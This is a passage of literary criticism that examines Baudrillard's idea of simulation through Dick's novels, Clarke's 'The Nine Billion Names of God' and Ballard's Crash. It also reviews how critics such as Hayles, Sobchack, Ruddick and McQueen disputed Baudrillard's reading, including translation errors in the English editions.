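The wrong title matters more than the wrong initial, because the Civil War is Baudrillard's only example of fiction that can do no more than resurrect the past. In *We Can Build You*, a small firm that makes pianos and electronic organs builds working simulacra of Abraham Lincoln and his secretary of war, Edwin Stanton. One of the partners hopes to restage the whole war with them, but the plan never gets beyond a business proposal. Baudrillard says that the people and events in such reconstructions are "empty of meaning", yet Dick's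 Lincoln argues with a property speculator about what separates a man from a machine. *The Simulacra* itself would have suited Baudrillard better. Its president is an android, and a succession of actresses plays the First Lady, who has died, so the government depends on likenesses of no living person.

Rosa also objects that doubles, which Baudrillard says have disappeared, are among Dick's most persistent obsessions. In the early story "Impostor" (1953), Spence Olham insists he is the man he remembers being, until he finds the real Olham's body and realises he is a robot with a bomb inside. The story starts from the copy's point of view, as Baudrillard would expect, but the body proves there was an original. In *Time Out of Joint* (1959), the hero escapes from a fake 1950s small town into the real world of 1998. Baudrillard's description fits some of Dick's fiction, including *Ubik*, but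 not all of it.

Rosa concludes that the link between Dick's novels and Baudrillard's simulacrum survives this "somewhat sloppy reading". That seems fair, since a reader can find the link in *Ubik* without help from Baudrillard's references. But the two men explain the loss of reality differently. Baudrillard argues that a long social development turned reality into a void, while Dick looks for the cause in people's minds or in the nature of things. Dick also hints that reality may never have been more than an agreement that people are lucky to reach at all.

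Unlike Baudrillard, Dick also hoped that the real would replace the fake. In "How to Build a Universe That Doesn't Fall Apart Two Days Later", he describes fake humans who invent fake realities and sell them to other fake humans, in "a very large version of Disneyland". (Rosa dates the essay to September 1977, but quotes a passage in which Dick gives the year as 1978.) This closely resembles Baudrillard, but the essay ends differently. Dick imagines that time will stop, living animals will replace the park's artificial ones and "a real bird will sing". He suspected that a true world, guaranteed by God, lay behind the fakes, whereas Baudrillard says Dick's fiction has no such outside. Yet Rosa considers Dick the more radical at this stage. Baudrillard's history leaves room for a golden age before the simulacra, while Dick suspected that every reality except the divine one might always have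 been fake.

### Too much reality

In *The Perfect Crime*, published in French in 1995, Baudrillard (1996) says that reality is "at its height" and that people suffer from an excess of it. He compares its spread to that of an animal species whose predators have died out. In the science fiction essay, he had complained that the real was a "lost object" that people could only dream about. He also now treats the real as a product of simulation rather than its opposite.

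Baudrillard now treats illusion as the opposite of simulation. By illusion he means that things appear to us without ever being fully present, as starlight reaches us long after it left the star, not that we are mistaken about them. If light travelled at infinite speed, he says, all the stars would be there at once and the sky would be unbearably bright. People use simulation to remove this distance and leave a world in which everything is known, recorded and completely real.

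This revision gives Baudrillard a better reason for the end of science fiction than he had in the essay. He says that people could make up for a lack of reality "with utopianism and imagination", but that nothing compensates for an excess of it. On this account, utopian and science fiction writers supplied what their world lacked, so they have no role in a world that lacks nothing. He anticipates the objection that poverty persists and the world looks far from finished, and answers that "we have to leap ahead of ourselves". But leaping ahead from present trends is a form of projection, which he had declared impossible.

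Baudrillard takes his illustration from "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953), a story by Arthur C. Clarke, who also wrote the screenplay of *2001* with Kubrick. Tibetan monks have spent centuries listing God's names, believing that the world will have served its purpose once the list is complete. They bring in a computer, which finishes the job in months. The technicians, who never believed the prophecy, are on their way down to the valley when the stars start to go out. Unlike HAL, which revolts, this computer does what its users ask, and the world ends because no names remain. It therefore fits the third order better than either computer in the essay. Clarke's ending depends on a God who gave the world a purpose, but Baudrillard removes God and uses the ending as a picture of people exhausting the world's possibilities "with no hope of salvation".

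It is uncertain how far the book breaks with Baudrillard's earlier work. Rosa suggests that he may be adding a fourth order of simulacra, in which people produce appearances and no longer produce reality, or that he may be renouncing the belief that any reality came before the simulacra. Rosa also quotes a passage that falls between these readings. According to this passage, reality existed for only a few centuries, because slower societies never had it and ours moves too fast to keep it.

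Rosa overstates the break. He says that Baudrillard no longer grieves over technically produced reality and merely accepts it, but Baudrillard calls its proliferation "our true catastrophe". Rosa could also find the word "hyperreal" only once in the book, in a remark about the bottle rack, an ordinary household object that Marcel Duchamp exhibited as art, but Baudrillard uses it again when he says that thought must become "more hyperreal than the real".

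Baudrillard did change his mind about other worlds, though. In "Simulacra and Science Fiction" he said that people could no longer imagine other universes, and he denied that Dick's fiction was about parallel ones. Rosa points out that in *The Perfect Crime* he asks why there should not be as many real worlds as imaginary ones.

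## Baudrillard's reading of Crash and the dispute over it

*Crash* is the only novel that Baudrillard examined closely as science fiction of the third order, simulation. Its narrator, named James Ballard like the author, directs advertising films and lives near London Airport. He survives a collision that kills a man in the other car, begins an affair with the man's widow, Dr Helen Remington, and falls in with Vaughan, a former television scientist who photographs car accidents, restages them and finds them sexually exciting. Vaughan plans to die in a collision with the film star Elizabeth Taylor. He misses her car and dies when his own goes off a motorway flyover and through the roof of an airport bus. The narrator then starts planning his own crash. Ballard writes in the flat vocabulary of an engineer's or surgeon's report. Ruddick repeats Ballard's anecdote about a publisher's reader who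 judged the author "beyond psychiatric help".

### Wounds, accidents and cameras

Baudrillard begins his essay on the novel by rejecting the common idea that machines are extensions of the body, which he attributes to thinkers from Marx to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. On this view, a whole body comes first and machines add to its powers, as a wheel does the work of a foot. In *Crash*, Baudrillard argues, technology takes the body apart and becomes an "extension of death". He quotes a scene in which Vaughan's photographs show drivers' injuries, which bear the shape of the machine, beside the handbrake or steering wheel that caused them.

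Baudrillard argues that such wounds turn the whole body into a surface for signs. He compares them to tattoos, initiation scars and the graffiti on New York subway trains. He contrasts them with the machine in Franz Kafka's "In the Penal Colony", which writes a condemned man's sentence into his flesh, because the scars in *Crash* carry no message. He is less clear about what kind of signs they are, writing that only a wounded body can exist "symbolically" but ending by calling the novel's universe "non-symbolic". In *Symbolic Exchange and Death* he had used "symbolic" for the rituals of gift and counter-gift that he thought bound older societies together. He may mean that Vaughan's circle has recovered the look of such rituals without the society around them, but he doesn't explain.

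Baudrillard also reverses the usual view of the accident. People usually treat a crash as an exception that engineers try to prevent and insurers account for. In *Crash*, Baudrillard says, the accident has "devoured the Rule". The characters arrange their driving, friendships and sex lives around it. He thinks most science fiction still depends on a contrast between function and dysfunction, as when HAL goes wrong in *2001*. A car that crashes in Ballard's novel does what the characters want, so there is no dysfunction left, and Baudrillard calls this world "hyper-functional".

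Ballard had come close to this idea in his introduction to the 1974 French edition, which Baudrillard had read. The introduction appeared in English the following year, with an interview by Ballard's French translator, Robert Louit. *Crash & Learn* (Ballard and Louit, 1975) describes the novel's subject in similar terms. Ballard calls road deaths a "pandemic cataclysm institutionalised in all industrial societies". A disaster that a society has institutionalised is hardly a breakdown, but the word "cataclysm" still implies a standard by which something has gone wrong, and Baudrillard recognises no such standard.

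For Baudrillard, there can be no perversion without a norm, so he denies that the violence in *Crash* distorts sex, adding in a parenthesis, "in comparison to what?" He finds no psychology, desire or death drive in the book, and says that a psychoanalytic critic could find them only by forcing extra meaning into it. The novel offers some support for this. Holliday (2017), in *Taking The Top Off His Skull*, quotes the narrator's description of a wrecked car and a sexual encounter as "conceptualized acts abstracted from all feeling". Holliday connects the characters' coldness with what Ballard called the "death of affect", the loss of pity and horror among people who had watched too many televised atrocities. Baudrillard describes the same numbness, but without the terror Ballard expresses in his introduction, where he calls it the "most terrifying casualty of the century".

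Baudrillard also says that the novel's "work of death" involves no mourning. According to Holliday's history of the book, Ballard's wife died of pneumonia on a family holiday in Spain in 1964, and several of the stories from which *Crash* grew are about men whose wives have died. One of these men restages his wife's fatal car accident in imaginary forms. Grief may therefore have helped produce the material, even if Baudrillard is right that the finished novel contains little of it.

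Baudrillard ends his reading with photography. Vaughan collects pictures of accidents, and he and his friends watch engineers crash a motorcycle with a dummy rider into a car containing a family of dummies. Helen Remington then suggests watching the collision again in slow motion. Baudrillard argues that people in this world anticipate an event, reproduce it and carry it out all at once, so Vaughan is not a voyeur who watches from outside. For him, the camera is as much a part of the traffic as the car radio. Evans's translation obscures Baudrillard's example by referring to Taylor's "simulated" death. The French word is *simultanée*, so Baudrillard means that Vaughan intends to die at the same moment as the actress, in a crash that he has simulated for months.

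This is the main reason Baudrillard calls *Crash* "the first great novel of the universe of simulation", though he gives Borges precedence "in a totally different register". Vaughan's crash exists as photographs and rehearsals before it happens on the road. The novel has no private or domestic world outside the traffic from which it would look abnormal. Ballard didn't have to invent the machinery either, since west London already had motorways, an airport and cameras. The novel therefore starts from models and gives them the look of ordinary life, as Baudrillard thought fiction now had to do.

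Ballard told Louit that he had left science fiction completely with his previous book, *The Atrocity Exhibition* (1970), and that *Crash* was not a science fiction novel, though people could read it as one. This agrees with Baudrillard's description of *Crash* as "SF which is no longer SF", but it also means that Baudrillard's best evidence for the future of the genre is a book that Ballard placed outside it.

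### Errors in the English translation

Evans's English translations of the two essays contradict each other about how *Crash* differs from other science fiction. In the *Crash* essay, other science fiction projects function and dysfunction into the future along the same lines as the normal world, but *Crash* does not. An almost identical sentence in "Simulacra and Science Fiction" says that *Crash* does project them this way. If the second version were right, Baudrillard's model for the new science fiction would use the method he had just declared impossible.

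The French text shows that Baudrillard did not change his mind between the two essays. Both essays, as printed in *Simulacres et simulation* (Baudrillard, 1981), contain the phrase *qu'elle projette dans le futur*, "which it projects into the future". The feminine pronoun *elle* refers to *la science-fiction*, which projects the old pair of function and dysfunction. The sentence in the *Crash* essay begins *C'est ce qui distingue*, "This is what distinguishes", but in the later essay Baudrillard dropped *C'est* and left the sentence without a main verb. Evans apparently supplied one, an understandable mistake, by turning "which it projects" into "is that it projects".

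The translation of another sentence affects the dispute over morality. The critics of 1991 were answering Evans's English version, which says the moral gaze "cannot touch" *Crash*, as if the book were immune to judgement. The French, *Nulle part n'affleure ce regard moral*, makes the weaker claim that this moral gaze surfaces nowhere in the book. That description is fairly accurate, since neither Vaughan nor the narrator condemns what they do.

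The mistranslation accounts for only part of the problem. Baudrillard also says that we will never know whether this world is good or bad, and he calls the novel "hypercritical", or beyond criticism. These claims don't follow from the narrator's silence. The narrator of Jonathan Swift's "A Modest Proposal" recommends that the Irish poor sell their infants as food and shows no sign of disapproval, but readers supply the disapproval themselves.

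### Whether Ballard's purpose decides the matter

Baudrillard knew he was contradicting Ballard. In his introduction to *Crash*, Ballard calls the book's ultimate role "cautionary", a warning against a "brutal, erotic and overlit realm". Baudrillard quotes this and replies that the novel is beyond its own author too. He also rejects a new "perverse logic" that he attributes to Ballard, but in the English text Ballard only asks whether there is "some deviant logic unfolding more powerful than that provided by reason".

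Hayles and Sobchack both use the cautionary sentence in Ballard's introduction as evidence against Baudrillard's reading of *Crash*. Whether or not that reading is correct, Ballard's stated purpose may not settle the matter. He also writes in the introduction that the writer now "has no moral stance" and can only offer hypotheses, as a scientist does. In his interview with Louit, he said that his position in *Crash* "hasn't been clarified" and that the reader must choose among the possibilities. He expected all readers to reach a point beyond which they could not accept what the book proposed. Peter Nicholls, the editor who published the introduction and the interview in English, had accused Ballard of "advocating" a way of life likely to kill people, and printed them to give the other side equal time.

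Ballard's later statements about *Crash* conflict. McQueen (2013), in the *International Journal of Baudrillard Studies*, quotes him telling the novelist Will Self in 1995 that the book "is not a cautionary tale" but a "psychopathic hymn". McQueen also dates Ballard's introduction to 1995, although Ballard wrote it two decades earlier. Yet after first seeing David Cronenberg's film of the novel, Ballard again called *Crash* a cautionary tale. He told Rodley (1997), in *Ballard in Conversation Immediately After His First Viewing of Crash*, that writers no longer come to the page with "a complete moral system". He also described the crashes to Rugoff (1997), in *J.G. Ballard*, as "a kind of profane mass". Holliday quotes a 2004 letter in which Ballard called the book "a deranged act of worship".

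The religious descriptions resemble Baudrillard's remark that the novel's neon, concrete and cars seem full of "an intense initiatory power". A critic who wants the author to settle the dispute would have to decide which of these statements to believe. Ruddick proposes a better rule, that critics may set aside an author's stated intention only if they have evidence from the text and its context. He finds too little such evidence in Baudrillard's essay.

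Ballard's own contribution to the 1991 debate does little to settle it. His only comment on Baudrillard's essay on *Crash*, which he had read some years before, was that he had "not really wanted to understand" it. He angrily attacked professors for turning "an innocent and naive fiction" into a discipline, and told them to study filling stations and cash machines instead. He excluded Baudrillard from this attack and praised *Amérique*, Baudrillard's book about travelling in the United States, as probably the cleverest piece of writing since Swift.

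Ruddick suspects that Ballard was angry with Baudrillard but moderated his reply because he admired Baudrillard's other books. That is possible, but the reply doesn't object to any particular claim in the essay. It also can't be a verdict on the other critics, because Ballard wrote it before he had read their replies. Ruddick learned this after finishing his article, along with the fact that Ballard's reply was a letter of 19 April 1991 to the journal's editor Csicsery-Ronay.

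### Desire, flight and pain

Hayles calls Baudrillard's reading brilliant, but she denies that desire is absent from *Crash*. The narrator is bored with ordinary sex. His excitement returns with Gabrielle, a young woman disabled by a crash, and it comes from the car's controls and the traces of her injuries. Hayles concludes that Ballard has "reconfigured and intensified" desire. The text supports her, since one of the passages Baudrillard himself quotes describes the photographs of wounds as "units in a new currency of pain and desire". Baudrillard also redefines sexual desire as the ability of bodies to exchange signs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the novel contains no desire. His case would be stronger if he said only that the characters' desire no longer depends on affection or on a particular person.

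Hayles also finds in *Crash* a drive towards transcendence, which Baudrillard thought had disappeared. Aircraft constantly pass over the characters, much of the action takes place on flyovers, and the narrator's wife takes flying lessons. Vaughan leaves the road for a moment before he dies. Hayles reads this imagery as a wish to escape physical limits, and Vaughan's death as a warning about where that wish leads.

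Hayles's argument about flight is weaker than her argument about desire. The characters spend most of the novel driving around the same few roads, and Holliday contrasts them with the Italian Futurists, who dreamed of ever greater speed. Vaughan and the narrator care about speed only because it produces crashes. Baudrillard quotes two passages about an immense traffic jam. In one, the narrator stands among the stationary cars and feels "completely at ease". Someone who longed to escape the road would not feel at ease there. The planes may instead show what the characters cannot have, which would fit both Baudrillard's closed world and Hayles's warning.

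In *Baudrillard's Obscenity* (1991), Sobchack answers from her own experience of recovering from major cancer surgery on her left thigh, which had lasted five hours and left a twelve-inch scar. Baudrillard had compared the wounds in *Crash* to new sexual organs. Sobchack says that hers was nothing like one, and that pain and numbness distracted her from erotic thoughts. She argues that he always treats the body as an object to look at and never as one that somebody lives in. For her, morality begins with the lived body, because people who can suffer can also feel for others who suffer.

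This is a serious objection to Baudrillard's claim that "*Crash* is our world". It is weaker against his reading of the novel, whose characters do respond to wounds as he describes. Sobchack accepts his description but says he gets the tone wrong. She hears disgust and irony in Ballard's clinical prose, and an enthusiasm in Baudrillard's that Ballard doesn't share. Her charge of enthusiasm is fair, since Baudrillard speaks of the book's "miracle" and "splendor" and so can't plausibly claim to make no value judgement. Ballard's disgust is harder to establish. Sobchack relies on the introduction and the novel's cold style, but Baudrillard uses the same style as evidence that nobody in the book is judging anything.

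### A deeper reality

Ruddick thinks Baudrillard was wrong about reality as well as morality. In Ballard's disaster novels, from *The Drowned World* (1962) onwards, a catastrophe destroys the surface of ordinary life and releases something more real that people had repressed. Ruddick calls this the "deep" real and identifies it with the unconscious. On this reading, the narrator's accident in *Crash* shows him that he and his culture secretly desire death. Hyperreality, by contrast, has nothing beneath it for a crash to uncover.

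Ruddick considers two features of the novel that seem to favour Baudrillard. One is that the narrator shares Ballard's name, which appears to erase the line between fiction and fact. Ruddick takes the shared name as a metaphor for the way hidden reality is superimposed on the visible world, and points out that Ballard said scars did not arouse him. The other is a scene in which radiator grilles, traffic and road signs look "super-real" to the narrator after his accident. Ruddick explains this as the narrator's unconscious leaking into what he sees.

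Ballard's introduction supports Ruddick here, because Ballard keeps a reality that Baudrillard said was gone. He agrees with Baudrillard that the external world has become a fiction and that the present has absorbed the future, but he locates "the one small node of reality left to us" inside our own heads. He also proposes applying Freud's distinction between the apparent and the hidden content of dreams to the external world.

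The novel supports both readings, sometimes within a few lines. McQueen quotes a passage in which the narrator calls his crash "the only real experience" he has had for years, as Ruddick's theory would predict. The narrator then says that road-safety films had made him feel as if his death "was being rehearsed years in advance". This is almost exactly Baudrillard's idea of a model that comes before the event, and it explains why the accident feels familiar as well as real. Neither Ruddick nor Baudrillard discusses the two remarks together.

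### Defences of Baudrillard

Bradley Butterfield's *Ethical Value and Negative Aesthetics* (1999), published in *PMLA*, defends Baudrillard's refusal to judge. It places Baudrillard and Ballard in a tradition of deliberately amoral writing that goes back to Nietzsche. Butterfield argues that such writing is useful to ethics and radical politics in a world managed through simulacra. He also sees a double standard in how readers allow novelists to imagine terrible things but are less lenient with theorists who do the same.

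Butterfield's defence would answer part of Sobchack's complaint if Baudrillard were offering a thought experiment. But Butterfield describes the characters' rituals as hypothetical and unrealistic, whereas Baudrillard says that nothing in *Crash* is really "invented". Butterfield can excuse the essay as a kind of fiction only by giving up its claim to describe the present.

Noys (2008), also in the *International Journal of Baudrillard Studies*, gives "hypercritical" a fuller meaning than Baudrillard did. Noys argues that modern culture produces its own controlled forms of opposition, such as shocking art funded by an advertising millionaire. A moral warning can become another such product, so a hypercritic tries to push the system past what it can absorb. Noys's main example is Ballard's *Super-Cannes* (2000), in which a psychiatrist keeps the executives of a business park healthy by prescribing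 them organised violence. Noys admits that extreme writing can also be absorbed, and thinks that Ballard's *Kingdom Come* (2006) undermines the hope of escaping through violence. His account makes Baudrillard's position easier to understand, but it draws on novels that Ballard wrote decades after *Crash*.

McQueen returns to the plot, which Baudrillard largely ignores. He thinks Baudrillard described the novel's simulated world but didn't notice how it collapses, although Baudrillard's own later ideas could have explained it. The stunt driver Seagrave dies in a crash while dressed as Elizabeth Taylor, before Vaughan can carry out his plan. The narrator says that in Vaughan's mind the actress "had already died". McQueen compares this to a gift too large to reciprocate. Seagrave's fake has replaced the event Vaughan wanted, and Vaughan can respond only with his own death. The episode is a better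 example of a copy coming before its original than any Baudrillard gives.

McQueen applies the phrase "only true accident" to Seagrave's death, but Ballard uses it for Vaughan's on the novel's first page. Vaughan had rehearsed his death many times, but he missed the actress and hit a bus. Baudrillard mentions the months of preparation but not the miss, even though the miss is awkward for his view that the real could never surpass the model. He might have replied that the failure changes nothing, because the narrator is soon designing his own crash.
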